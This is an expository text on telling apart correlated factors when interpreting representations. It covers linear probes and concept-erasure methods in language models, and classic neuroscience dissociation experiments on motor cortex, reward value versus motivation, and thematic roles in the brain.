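In their proof, Kumar and colleagues assume conditions that favour the probe. The network stores the concept of interest and the other factor in separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone can separate the training examples perfectly. They then look at the examples closest to the boundary of a "clean" max-margin probe, which uses only the concept's coordinates. If the other factor can also separate these examples by their concept labels, a max-margin probe trained on all the coordinates will give the other factor some weight.

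A numerical example shows why. Give each noun an animacy coordinate of +2 or −2 and a role coordinate that is positive for subjects and negative for objects. Let the role signal be weaker in matched nouns, at ±1, than in conflict nouns, at ±3. A clean role probe labels all four kinds of noun correctly, but the matched nouns are only 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that gives animacy a weight of 1 and role a weight of 2 does better by the max-margin standard:

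- An animate subject at (2, 1) scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4.
- An inanimate subject at (−2, 3) scores 1×(−2) + 2×3 = 4.

The objects score −4. The weight vector has length √5, so every noun is 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 units from the boundary, and no other straight boundary leaves a wider gap. The probe therefore uses animacy to widen the gap, even though this does not improve its accuracy. It will make mistakes on new nouns with weak role signals. For example, an animate object at (2, −0.5) scores 1×2 + 2×(−0.5) = 1, so the probe labels it "subject".

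The theorem guarantees that the other factor gets some weight, but that weight may be small. The guarantee depends on the max-margin objective and the condition about the nearest examples.

### Why removal damages the wrong factor

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in methods that remove a concept, such as an author's gender, from a network's activations. Many of these methods use a probe to find the concept. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the component of every activation along the probe's weights, and repeats until linear probes can no longer detect the concept.

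If a probe mixes two factors, deleting its direction from the activations changes both. In the numerical example, every animate noun has an animacy coordinate of 2 before the deletion, whatever its role. Deleting the component along the role probe's weights moves animate subjects from (2, 1) to (1.2, −0.6) and animate objects from (2, −3) to (2.8, −1.4). The animacy coordinate now depends on role, the property the researcher wanted to remove. Kumar and colleagues prove that later deletions cannot undo this kind of damage, and that enough of them can erase everything in the activations.

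To test these conclusions on real networks, the researchers first trained classifiers not to use the unwanted concept, giving each one only examples that shared the same value of that concept. They then froze the classifiers. Successful removal should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as *never*, which are common in contradictions. The researchers varied how often the contradiction and negation labels agreed in the data supplied to INLP, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%. At every level above 50%, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

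Stopping early did not solve the problem. In artificial text where the labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier was more sensitive to the unwanted concept when accuracy began to fall than it had been before removal. At that point, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25%.

These results also cast doubt on amnesic probing, a method for testing whether a model uses a concept. Researchers remove the concept with INLP and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using it. The classifiers in these experiments did not use the concept, yet their performance dropped.

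### More precise removal

Later methods are designed to limit the damage. LEACE (2023) changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting the concept. It can still remove useful information when the concept covaries with something the researcher wants to keep. SPLICE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second property the researcher chooses.

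One test of SPLICE used language models that complete sentences about people's jobs. The aim was to remove stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep factual information, such as the difference between *waiter* and *waitress*. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point increase in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE, while both methods almost eliminated the effect of stereotypes. In two older Llama models, however, SPLICE made the factual effect stronger than it was originally, so preserving the covariance did not preserve the model's behaviour exactly. SPLICE also requires labels for the property to be protected, so researchers must already know which property is at risk.

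*MANCE*, by Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), uses a nonlinear probe to decide how to edit each activation, but allows changes only in directions in which activations from similar natural inputs already vary. It does not need a list of properties to protect. In 119 settings covering text and images, the best version removed concepts more thoroughly than earlier methods for the same loss of other information. A probe that has learned the wrong factor could still misdirect the edits. Some loss of other information may also be unavoidable when a concept is erased completely, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes.

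### Whitening and conflict items in training

To improve the probe itself, Holstege and colleagues first "whiten" the activations, removing correlations between coordinates and rescaling them to equal variance. Probes favour high-variance directions, so this removes the advantage of a strongly encoded factor, even if the researcher does not know which factor that is. In one test, on photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, whitening raised a bird-type probe's accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. Whitening made no significant difference when the task was to detect contradictions and the misleading cue was negation. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may sometimes need it.

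Whitening can help only if feature and role disagree in some training items. In the first example above, the matched items differ only along the line *au* + *bv*, and rescaling that line does not separate *u* from *v*.

The number of exceptions a probe needs depends on the data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between pairs such as positive sentiment and science. In two small language models, probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less accurately above that. The correlation of 0.39 between animacy and role in the English clauses discussed earlier is below that level, though the threshold may differ for other models and concepts.

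Some researchers deliberately add training examples in which the two factors don't occur together. In the data that Bajwa and Poesio used to train sycophancy probes, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detected only agreement would misclassify those replies.

The feature-strength study tested a similar remedy by adding one conflict cell, labelled by the weaker property, to the training data. Nearly every classifier moved toward that property, and in 69% of pairs the classifier then labelled the remaining conflict cell correctly. The remedy generally failed when the difference in strength was very large, and most failures involved safety-related properties such as lying.

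## First step: list the rival encodings and write down what each predicts

Adding conflict items to the training data helps only if the researcher knows which rival factor the items should conflict with. A dissociating test, which varies one factor while holding another fixed, therefore starts with a list of candidate encodings and what each predicts. Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999), in *Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex*, did this for a monkey's wrist movements.

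### Three properties of a wrist movement

The primary motor cortex, or M1, is a strip of the brain's surface that sends movement commands towards the spinal cord. Physiologists long argued over whether its neurons represent muscles or movements. In early experiments with simple finger and wrist movements, the firing of many M1 neurons varied with force. In later reaching experiments, the activity of the population varied with the hand's direction and speed.

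The argument was hard to settle because the properties normally occur together. When a person holds out a hand palm down and raises it at the wrist, the hand moves upwards, the wrist joint extends, and the extensor muscles contract. As long as the forearm stays in that posture, every upward movement extends the wrist and uses much the same muscles. A neuron that fires during upward movements could therefore represent the direction in space, the joint movement or the muscle activity.

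Turning the forearm over breaks this link. With the palm up, raising the hand flexes the wrist, so the same direction in space now requires the opposite joint movement.

Kakei and colleagues trained a monkey to grip a handle that turned about both axes of the wrist and moved a cursor on a screen. The monkey had to move the cursor from the centre to one of eight surrounding targets within 200 milliseconds by turning its wrist 20°. It did this with its forearm palm down, palm up and halfway between. It had been training for more than eight years by the time of the recordings.

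### The prediction table

The researchers needed a quantity for which the three candidates predicted different values, and they chose the neuron's preferred direction. For movements in direction θ, the firing rate of a neuron with cosine tuning is

*r*(θ) = *b* + *k* cos(θ − *p*),

where *b* is its average rate, *k* is the strength of its tuning and *p* is its preferred direction, at which it fires most. The question was how far *p* would shift when the forearm turned by 180°.

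Two of the predictions follow from geometry. A neuron that represents direction in space should prefer the same direction in every posture, so the shift should be 0°. A neuron that represents joint movement might fire most for extension. Extension raises the hand when the palm is down and lowers it when the palm is up, so this neuron's preferred direction should shift by 180° between the two postures.

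The answer for muscles is less obvious, because turning the forearm also changes the direction in which each muscle pulls. Kakei and colleagues therefore recorded from 27 muscles of the forearm, upper arm and shoulder. Seven were active before the movement began in all three postures. The researchers calculated a preferred direction for each of the seven, in the same way as for a neuron, and found that these directions shifted by 71.1° on average.

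| Candidate encoding | Predicted shift in preferred direction | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in space | 0° | Geometry |
| Muscle activity | 71° on average (range 46° to 90°) | Recordings from seven muscles |
| Joint movement | 180° | Geometry |

A plausible guess at the prediction for muscles would have made the test misleading. Since muscles move the joint, a researcher might have assumed that the muscles' preferred directions turn with it, by 180°. But a neuron that followed the muscles exactly would have shifted by 71°, which is closer to the prediction for direction in space than to 180°.

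### What the neurons did

Of 125 M1 neurons that were active during the task, 88 had a preferred direction in all three postures. The researchers calculated these directions from activity in the 100 milliseconds before each movement, which excluded feedback from the moving limb.

Half of the neurons, 44 of 88, behaved as if they encoded direction in space. Their preferred directions shifted by 12° on average, and for 38 of them the shift was not statistically significant. Another 28 behaved like muscles, with an average shift of 70°. The largest shift in this group was 147°, which is still less than the prediction for joint movement. The remaining 16 fitted neither pattern. Some shifted clockwise between the first two postures and anticlockwise between the next two, which none of the three candidate encodings predicts.

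If the forearm had stayed in one posture, all 88 neurons would simply have looked tuned to direction. Turning the forearm revealed two large groups, and Kakei and colleagues concluded that M1 represents both muscles and movements. But of the 44 neurons whose tuning followed direction in space, 27 also carried some information about the arm, since their peak firing rate changed by more than 30% with posture. A later study, *A posture subspace in primary motor cortex*, also found information about both posture and the goal of the movement in M1, in largely separate components of the population's activity.

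All the neurons came from one highly trained animal, so the proportions may differ in others. But the task alone doesn't explain the result, because neurons in another area responded differently during the same task. Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (2001), in *Direction of action is represented in the ventral premotor cortex*, recorded from the same monkey in that area, which sends strong input to M1. There, 61 of 65 tuned neurons followed the direction of movement in space, and the peak firing of most of them did not change with posture. They also became active about 124 milliseconds before the movement began, compared with 97 for similar neurons in M1. This timing fits the idea that the brain first plans a movement in space and then works out which muscles to use.

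### Several candidates in one row

"Direction in space" could mean the direction of the hand, the cursor or the target. All three lay in the same direction on every trial, so a neuron that represented any one of them would have shifted by 0°. The 1999 paper acknowledges this in a note. Earlier work had found that 11 of 79 M1 neurons responded to a particular target whatever movement it required. Kakei and colleagues thought this proportion was too small to account for half of their sample, but they said that only a further experiment could separate target from direction.

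The 2001 paper repeats the point for premotor cortex, where it matters more because nearly every neuron falls in that row. The results are strong evidence against muscles and joints as the source of those neurons' tuning, but they provide no evidence for hand direction over cursor direction. An experimenter could separate those two by making the cursor move left whenever the hand moved right.

### The dispute over intermediate shifts

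Later experiments found less clear-cut groups. Yanai, Adamit and colleagues (2008), in *Coordinate transformation is first completed downstream of primary motor cortex*, had monkeys exert force at the wrist without moving it, in two hand postures. Neurons in motor cortex followed a frame of reference between those of space and muscles, while neurons in the spinal cord behaved like muscles. Oby, Ethier and Miller (2012), in *Movement representation in the primary motor cortex*, used a similar task and found a single-peaked distribution of shifts, with most between 0° and the typical shift of a muscle.

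These studies differ more in their distributions of shifts than in their averages. Todorov reports in *Recurrent neural networks trained in the presence of noise* that the average M1 shift in the 1999 data was 46% of the muscles' shift, and Yanai and colleagues found a similar average. But an average near one half can come from a single group of neurons that all shift about half as far as the muscles, or from two groups, one that barely shifts and one that shifts as far as the muscles do. The distribution had two peaks in the 1999 data and was closer to having one in the later data. Todorov notes that the later task was slower and involved no movement, and that the recording sites may have differed slightly, but doesn't think either difference clearly explains the discrepancy.

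His simulations raise a deeper problem for the muscle row, because they show that a population can control muscles without being tuned as muscles are. He trained small networks to turn the direction of a target and the posture of the forearm into muscle activity, with random noise added to their signals. The training rewarded only correct muscle activity, yet the units' preferred directions shifted by an average of 31°, or 44% of the muscles' rotation.

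As a simplified example, suppose two neurons both fire most for upward targets in every posture, but one drives the muscles in a direction 35° to the left of the target and the other 35° to the right. If turning the forearm almost silences the first neuron and excites the second, their combined output rotates by nearly 70°, although neither neuron's preferred direction has changed. Todorov's networks combined this mechanism with real shifts in tuning.

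The table's predictions concern what a neuron's tuning follows, and they do not settle what the neuron is for. A neuron with a shift of 0° might still help control muscles. The shape of the distribution does not settle the question either. When Todorov let only half of the units drive the muscles, and prevented those units from signalling back to the others, the shifts separated into two groups much as they had in the monkey.

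The measured value for muscles has also been challenged. In *Changes in wrist muscle activity with forearm posture*, de Rugy, Davoodi and Carroll (2012) asked people to aim forces with the wrist while a device tightly controlled their posture. The muscles' preferred directions rotated by 88% of the forearm's rotation, compared with about 40% in the monkey. For a 180° turn, that would be a shift of about 158°, only 22° from the prediction for joint movement. If monkey muscles behaved the same way, the 28 "muscle-like" neurons would be intermediate too.

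Kakei and colleagues measured muscles in the animal that supplied the neurons and saw comparable muscle activity in a second monkey, so the human result does not overturn theirs. But it makes the muscle row the least secure of the three, and is a good reason not to borrow a prediction from another species or task. The finding that many M1 neurons keep a nearly constant preferred direction does not depend on that row. In *Diverse coordinate frames on sensorimotor areas in visuomotor transformation*, Fujiwara, Lee and colleagues (2017), including Kakei, decoded brain scans from people doing a visually guided movement task. They found frames related to space, frames related to the body and intermediate ones along the pathways from vision to movement, so an intermediate frame now belongs on the list of candidates from the start.

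### What happens when a candidate is missing

A table can compare only the candidates listed in it. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, simulated the problem of a missing candidate in an artificial network, where they knew the right answer. They trained the network to sort small photographs into ten classes, including trucks and automobiles. One output unit gave the probability that a picture showed a truck, and they treated it as a neuron whose selectivity an experimenter wants to discover.

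They showed the network 1,000 test images of each class. The unit responded most to trucks, and whether an image showed a truck explained 61% of the variance in its response. They then considered an experimenter who had not thought to include trucks. Among the other nine classes, automobiles produced the strongest response and explained 30% of the variance. That experimenter would probably conclude that the unit was selective for automobiles.

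A researcher looking only at the smaller data set would not notice the mistake, because the regression coefficients for automobiles and trucks were both significant at *p* < 0.001. The first network classified only about 53% of its test images correctly, but a convolutional network with 94.6% accuracy gave the same pattern.

Bae and colleagues point to a similar case in real neurons. Researchers often classify cells in the sensory cortex by comparing their responses to a soft brush and a painful pinch with forceps. These stimuli differ in texture as well as painfulness. When one group tested the two properties separately, most of the neurons that had seemed to represent pain were highly selective for texture and only weakly selective for painfulness.

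In the usual reaching task for studying motor cortex, a monkey moves its hand from a central point to targets around it. Kashefi, Michaels and colleagues point out that direction therefore covaries with the arm's final posture, so they trained two macaques to reach between all combinations of five targets instead. Direction also explains much less of the activity when monkeys move freely. Aflalo and Graziano, in *Relationship between Unconstrained Arm Movements and Single-Neuron Firing*, recorded spontaneous arm movements and found that the hand's direction in space accounted for an average of 8% of the variance in a neuron's firing, and its speed for 1%. Some of the remaining variance must be noise, but much of it could reflect properties that the usual tasks do not vary.

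No procedure guarantees a complete list. A researcher can make omissions less likely by asking what else changes whenever the property of interest changes, and by including stimuli for which none of the listed encodings predicts a distinctive response.

### The procedure applied to a probe

The same four steps work for a probe that tells subjects from objects in a language model:

1. Name the candidates. Animacy and grammatical role are two, but subjects also usually come before the verb, and they usually name the doer of the action.
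2. Tabulate what each candidate predicts for something measurable, here the probe's label for *onion* in particular sentences. If theory does not supply a prediction, measure it, as Kakei and colleagues did for muscles.
3. Find the conditions where the rows differ. If two rows are the same throughout, add a condition that separates them or treat them as one candidate.
4. State in advance which results would count against each candidate, and which would count against all of them.

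| Property the probe detects | "The chef chopped the onion" | "The onion chopped the chef" | "The onion was chopped by the chef" | "The onion, the chef chopped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate noun | Object | Object | Object | Object |
| Noun before the verb | Object | Subject | Subject | Subject |
| Grammatical subject | Object | Subject | Subject | Object |
| Doer of the action | Object | Subject | Object | Object |

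The first two sentences are the matched and conflict examples from the grid. They separate animacy from the rest, but with only these two, a researcher could mistake a word-order detector for a subject detector. The passive sentence separates the grammatical subject from the doer. The last sentence, whose word order is rare but grammatical, separates the grammatical subject from the noun before the verb.

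Before running the probe, the researcher can now write down which results would count against each candidate. If the probe consistently labels *onion* "object" in the second sentence and others like it, that counts against every candidate except animacy. If it labels *onion* "subject" in the last sentence, that counts against grammatical role, even if the probe scored well on ordinary text. If it labels *onion* "subject" in the first sentence, none of the listed candidates fits, and the researcher needs to add another.

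## Second step in neural recording: vary one factor and hold the other fixed

Kakei and colleagues separated direction in space from joint movement by turning the monkey's forearm over. Other pairs of factors are harder to separate. For example, making a reward larger also makes the animal more motivated to earn it. Researchers have handled such cases by adding a third quantity that affects the two factors differently, swapping which item plays which role, or presenting every combination of the two factors.

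### A threatened penalty separates value from motivation

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eye sockets, fire strongly when a monkey expects a reward it likes. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, a review by Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014), explains that this firing could reflect either the reward's value or the monkey's motivation, because a larger reward is worth more to the monkey and also makes it try harder. Feeding the monkey until it is full makes the neurons fire less, but this doesn't separate the two explanations because it lowers both the reward's value and the monkey's motivation.

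Roesch and Olson (2004) separated the two by threatening a penalty, which makes a trial less attractive but gives the monkey another reason to perform well. At the start of each trial, two cues indicated how much juice the monkey would earn for a correct response and how long a time-out it would face for a mistake. The monkey then had to remember a location and, after a delay, look towards it.

| Trial type | Juice if correct | Time-out if wrong | Value | Motivation |
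|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 3 drops | 1 second | High | High |
| Neutral | 1 drop | 1 second | Middle | Low |
| Large penalty | 1 drop | 8 seconds | Low | High |

If we code value as +1, 0 and −1 down the table, and motivation as 1, 0 and 1, the two are perfectly correlated in the first two rows. Over all three rows, their correlation is zero if each row is equally frequent. The decisive comparison is between neutral and large-penalty trials, which offer the same juice and differ only in the time-out. When the time-out is longer, a neuron that represents value should fire less, and one that represents motivation should fire more.

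These predictions assume that monkeys dislike the long time-out and work harder to avoid it, and Roesch and Olson tested both assumptions. When the monkeys could choose, they preferred large rewards to small ones and avoided large penalties more often than small ones. They also abandoned fewer trials, made fewer errors and responded faster on both large-reward and large-penalty trials than on neutral trials.

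The two frontal areas responded differently to large penalties. On average, the 176 orbitofrontal neurons fired most on large-reward trials and least on large-penalty trials, as they would if they tracked value. The 135 neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fired more on both kinds of trial than on neutral trials, as they would if they tracked motivation. The orbitofrontal result is also hard to explain as a prediction of juice alone. The monkeys made fewer errors on large-penalty trials, so they were slightly more likely to get their one drop of juice than on neutral trials, yet the orbitofrontal neurons fired less.

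The premotor result has more possible explanations, since arousal and cue salience should also rise with both large rewards and large penalties. Bissonette, Roesch and colleagues argue against general arousal because the increase appeared in neurons tuned to the direction of the response and lasted until the monkey responded. They interpret it as motivation strengthening the motor command. But the monkeys also moved their eyes sooner on these trials, so the task cannot separate motivation from preparation for a quicker movement. Roesch and Olson also did not combine a large reward with a large penalty. That fourth condition would have given a second test, because it should be highly motivating but of only middling value.

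### How later researchers used and questioned the result

Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, adapted the design for six rats. They recorded from the ventral striatum, a deeper structure that some theories link to value and others to motivation. On each trial, one of three smells signaled a large sugary reward, a small one, or a small one with a risk of bitter quinine if the rat made a mistake. The researchers measured firing before a light showed the rat which way to go, so the direction of movement could not affect the firing.

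Of 333 neurons, 111 fired more in response to the smells. Of these, the 57 that also fired more when the reward arrived followed value on average, and the 34 that fired less when it arrived followed motivation. One brain area therefore contains both kinds of neuron, and an average over the whole area would have mixed them.

The division is less clear in single neurons. Among neurons whose firing increased at the reward, 30% fired significantly less for the quinine smell than for the small-reward smell, and 7% fired significantly more. Among those whose firing decreased, 9% fired less and 21% fired more. These proportions differed significantly between the groups, but most neurons in each group showed no significant difference between the two smells. The behavioural check was also weaker than in the monkeys. The rats moved faster for a large reward, but their gain in accuracy was not quite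 significant (*p* = 0.07).

The same reasoning works with brain scans if people rate how pleasant they expect an outcome to be. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* defines value as the rating and saliency as the rating's squared distance from the neutral point, 5. Ratings of 2 and 8 therefore differ widely in value but have the same saliency. When both quantities were included in one regression, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the left posterior parietal cortex still increased with value.

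*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories of the orbitofrontal cortex, cites Roesch and Olson among the evidence that the area represents the values of options. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) suggested that the apparent value signals in several studies represent something more specific, such as the size or taste of the reward. In a later *Correction*, they acknowledged that one of those studies, by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, offers a strong counterargument. Monkeys in that study chose between pairs of juices, and the slopes of the neurons' responses to the two juices changed between sessions along with the juices' relative value. A neuron that responded to a fixed ingredient would not obviously do this.

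Spatial attention is another possible explanation of value signals, because animals tend to look at whatever promises the most reward. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, showed two monkeys pairs of pictures they had learned to associate with different amounts of juice. A cue told the monkeys which picture to watch for a change in brightness, so the watched picture could be the more or the less rewarding one. Orbitofrontal neurons mainly represented the value of the more rewarding picture, wherever the monkey was attending, so spatial attention is unlikely to explain value signals. The experiment does not separate value from salience, though, because the picture that promised more juice was also more salient. Separating those two requires an unpleasant outcome, such as Roesch and Olson's time-outs.

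### Exchanging who does what to whom

An experimenter can keep the words of a sentence the same and swap which noun is the agent (the doer of the action) and which is the patient (the one affected by it). "The cow chased the crow" and "The crow chased the cow" contain the same words, so a brain area that represents only which words are present should respond identically to both.

Frankland and Greene (2020) built a stimulus set this way in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*. They combined six nouns (*moose*, *cow*, *hog*, *crow*, *goose* and *hawk*) with eight verbs, leaving out sentences in which an animal acted on its own kind. This gave 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 sentences, with each noun appearing 40 times as agent and 40 times as patient. All the nouns name animals, so animacy could not predict role. The sentences appeared at random in the active or passive voice, which broke the usual link between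 being the agent and coming first.

The researchers analysed brain scans from 48 people who read each sentence once. To find out whether an area represents broad roles, such as agent, or narrow roles tied to one verb, such as chaser, they trained encoders on descriptions of 200 sentences and tested them on the other 40. The encoders differed in what they could carry over from one sentence to another, as the table shows for "The cow chased the crow".

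| Encoder | To "The crow chased the cow" | To "The cow attacked the hawk" | To "The cow chased the hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | *Cow* and *crow* | *Cow* | *Cow* |
| Broad roles | Nothing | *Cow* as agent | *Cow* as agent |
| Narrow roles | Nothing | Nothing | *Cow* as chaser |

An encoder that combined all these descriptions predicted activity in one area, near the front of the medial prefrontal cortex. Its predictions there also distinguished sentences with exchanged roles (*p* = 0.012). When the researchers tested the simpler encoders separately, only the one with narrow roles predicted this area's response to new sentences (*p* = 0.008). Activity there appears to mark a cow as a chaser without marking it as an agent in general.

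In the left mid-superior temporal cortex, an area above the ear that the researchers had chosen in advance, broad roles did better, though the evidence is weaker than for the prefrontal area. A search within the area found a cluster of 13 voxels whose activity the broad-role encoder predicted. The result was only a trend (*p* = 0.078) when the researchers located the cluster using all but one participant and tested it in the one left out, repeating this for each person. However, the encoders' relative performance differed across the brain areas tested. This difference was highly significant, and a general advantage of one encoder over another cannot explain it.

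### Role or grammar in the temporal cortex

Exchanging the nouns in "The cow chased the crow" also exchanges the subject and the object. Even in a passive sentence, linguists can treat the agent as the underlying subject. An area that appears to represent agents might therefore represent underlying subjects instead.

Frankland and Greene included four verbs about mental states to separate a noun's semantic role from its position as underlying subject or object. In "The hawk frightened the moose", the hawk causes the experience and the moose has it. In "The hawk noticed the moose", the hawk has the experience and the moose gives rise to it. One encoder grouped whatever gives rise to an experience with agents and whoever has the experience with patients, so the noticed moose was in the same group as an attacker. Another encoder grouped the nouns by underlying subject and object.

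The first encoder predicted activity in the temporal area (*p* = 0.01) and the second did not (*p* = 0.16). But the difference between the two was not significant (*p* = 0.14), so the result favours event roles but doesn't rule out grammar. The verbs also don't show what the "agents" have in common. Frankland and Greene note that they may be causes, or whatever was in place before the event began, or things that move, since a reader who imagines a moose noticing a hawk will probably imagine the hawk moving. Alternatively, the area may single out the affected animal as the focus and define the other in relation to it.

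### Separate areas or a shared code

In an earlier experiment, published in 2015, Frankland and Greene reported that one part of the temporal area carried the identity of the agent and a neighbouring part carried the identity of the patient. They compared these parts to a computer's data registers, each of which holds the current value of one variable.

Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalysed the data from one of the 2015 experiments, in which 25 participants read sentences made from four nouns (*man*, *girl*, *dog* and *cat*) and five verbs. They compared a localist hypothesis, in which agents and patients activate separate sets of voxels, with a distributed one, in which their patterns add together in the same voxels.

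The original analysis had decoded one role at a time. If a region responds strongly to the agent and weakly to the patient, a decoder for the patient alone has to treat all the variation due to the agent as noise, and may fail even though the region carries information about both. Lalisse and Smolensky therefore modelled the two roles together. To identify the agent in a held-out sentence, they gave the decoder the true patient, combined it with each of the four possible agents, and chose the combination whose predicted pattern best matched the scan, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Knowing the patient should not help if the region carries no information about patients.

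| Region in the 2015 study | Agent, modelled alone | Agent, both roles modelled | Patient, modelled alone | Patient, both roles modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Agent" region | 25.6% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| "Patient" region | 25.9% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 27.3% |

With both roles modelled, the decoder's accuracy exceeded 25% for each role in each region. For the patient role, the improvement over the single-role model was significant in both regions. Lalisse and Smolensky concluded that each region carries information about both roles, which contradicts the localist hypothesis.

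These effects are very small. Each person read 360 sentences, so 26.1% is about four more correct answers per person than guessing would give. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

A region that represented only which nouns were in the sentence, not their roles, could also produce these scores, because once the patient is identified as *dog*, the other noun must be the agent. Lalisse and Smolensky tested for this by exchanging the role labels in the held-out sentences, which should reduce accuracy to about 25% if the patterns are specific to roles. Accuracy within each region was between 25.1% and 25.8%, never significantly above chance. But when they combined the regions, they could still identify agents from the patterns for patients, with 25.9% accuracy (*p* = 0.015). They called the evidence for role-specific patterns equivocal.

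The 2020 experiment provides only weak evidence for separate regions. Information about agents and patients again appeared in neighbouring clusters with the same layout, but the two clusters did not differ significantly in which role they carried. A shared code would produce this result, but so could a noisy measurement of separate regions. The evidence that temporal cortex carries information about roles is stronger than the evidence that each role has its own region there.

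### Every picture with every question

A crossed design presents every combination of two factors, ideally equally often. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) used one in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* to study how people remember things in context. They recorded from 3,109 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for memory. The 16 participants had epilepsy, and their doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures.

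On each trial, a participant read a question such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", then saw two pictures one after the other and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session used five questions and four pictures, such as a biscuit or a train. The four pictures make 12 ordered pairs, and each pair appeared five times with each question, giving 300 trials. Every picture appeared 30 times with every question, so picture and question did not predict each other.

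The researchers measured each neuron's firing while a picture was on the screen and the question was not. They used a two-way analysis of variance, which tests for an effect of the picture averaged over questions, an effect of the question averaged over pictures, and an interaction. An interaction means that the response to a picture and question together differs from what adding the two separate effects would give. At the strict threshold they used (*p* < 0.001), about three neurons would be significant for each effect by chance.

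| Significant effects | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 511 |
| Question only | 119 |
| Picture and question, no interaction | 55 |
| Interaction and picture | 13 |
| Interaction and question | 8 |
| Interaction, picture and question | 18 |
| Interaction only | 11 |

The picture affected the firing of 597 neurons and the question affected 200, including 73 affected by both. One neuron fired whenever the biscuit appeared, whatever the question. Another fired during every picture if the question had been "Older?". Only 50 neurons showed an interaction between picture and question. One of these fired when the train followed the question about which image was brighter, but not for other combinations.

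Neurons other than the 11 with only an interaction effect could also represent a specific combination. Suppose a neuron fires for only one of the 20 combinations. Its average response is higher for the picture and the question in that combination than for the others. About 16% of the variance between combinations comes from the picture, 21% from the question and 63% from the interaction, so with enough trials all three effects would be significant. The total of 50 is therefore the better estimate of how many neurons depended on the combination, though it is still small compared with 597 and 200.

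Some of that difference comes from the method. Before each session, the researchers showed the participant about 100 pictures and kept four that made individual neurons respond selectively. This raised the number of picture neurons, and the researchers did not screen questions or combinations in the same way, so the proportion of picture neurons is weak evidence about the brain as a whole. The finding that 524 of the 597 picture neurons showed no significant effect of the question is more informative, because the researchers had not chosen the pictures for that. Even so, the test was strict, and some of those neurons may still respond slightly to the question.

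Conjunctive neurons were most common in the hippocampus and parahippocampal cortex, but made up only about 2.3% of the neurons in each. In rodents, hippocampal activity often depends on the combination of an item and its context. Bausch and colleagues suggest that people rely more on separate neurons for item and context. These neurons can represent a combination by firing together, and because they can also fire separately, a memory can generalise.

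Crossing the pictures with the questions removed the correlation between them, but "Bigger?" and "Like better?" still differ in their wording, in the rule for comparing the pictures, and in what the participant has to think about while looking at them. A question neuron could be responding to any of these differences. The researchers argue against a brief shift of attention as the explanation, because the neurons distinguished the questions from before the first picture appeared until the participant decided. They also describe their questions as an "interactive" context, one that changes how a person processes the picture, and call for tests with contexts that do not, such as a background. Asking the same question in different words would separate the effect of the wording from that of the rule.

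## Second step in neural networks: swapped words, new role fillers and alternating players

Conflict items are much easier to test in a network than in a brain. A monkey may need months of training for a new condition, but a researcher can rewrite a sentence in seconds, run both versions through a language model and compare the activations. It is harder to find a change that breaks one pairing without introducing another.

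### Swapping the subject and the object

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained the subject and object probes described earlier on ordinary text, then scored them separately on matched and conflict nouns. They sorted the nouns using a probe on the model's word embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before taking context into account. They counted a word as a typical subject if this probe gave it a probability above 0.5 of being a subject, and as a typical object otherwise. A conflict noun is one whose actual role differs from this guess. The sorting therefore covers animacy and any other property of a word that may indicate its role.

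The probes classified matched nouns accurately at every layer of BERT. On conflict nouns they did badly in the early layers and improved gradually over the first half of the network. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them. This pattern follows partly from the method, because the word-embedding probe gets every conflict noun wrong by definition, but the method doesn't explain the later improvement. Matched nouns dominate the average over all nouns and kept it high at every layer, which hid that improvement.

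The other words in a sentence might also reveal a noun's role. To rule this out, the researchers searched their texts for clauses whose subject and object were both nouns and both singular or both plural, then swapped the two, producing sentences such as "A hand raises her girl". The original and swapped sentences differ only in word order. In the later layers, the probes classified both versions accurately. They assigned a noun a much higher probability of being a subject when it was the subject of a swapped sentence than when it was the object of the original.

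Swapping two nouns also changes which one comes earlier. The researchers therefore trained and tested new probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled, moving no word more than two places, which roughly preserves whether a noun comes early or late. The new probes still did well on matched nouns but were close to chance on conflict nouns, so rough position cannot explain the original result.

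The probes could still be detecting nouns that come before their verb. In "The chef chopped the onion", moving *chef* two places puts it after the verb, so the scrambling removes this cue along with the grammar. The swapped sentences do not rule out this explanation either, as the earlier table of predictions showed.

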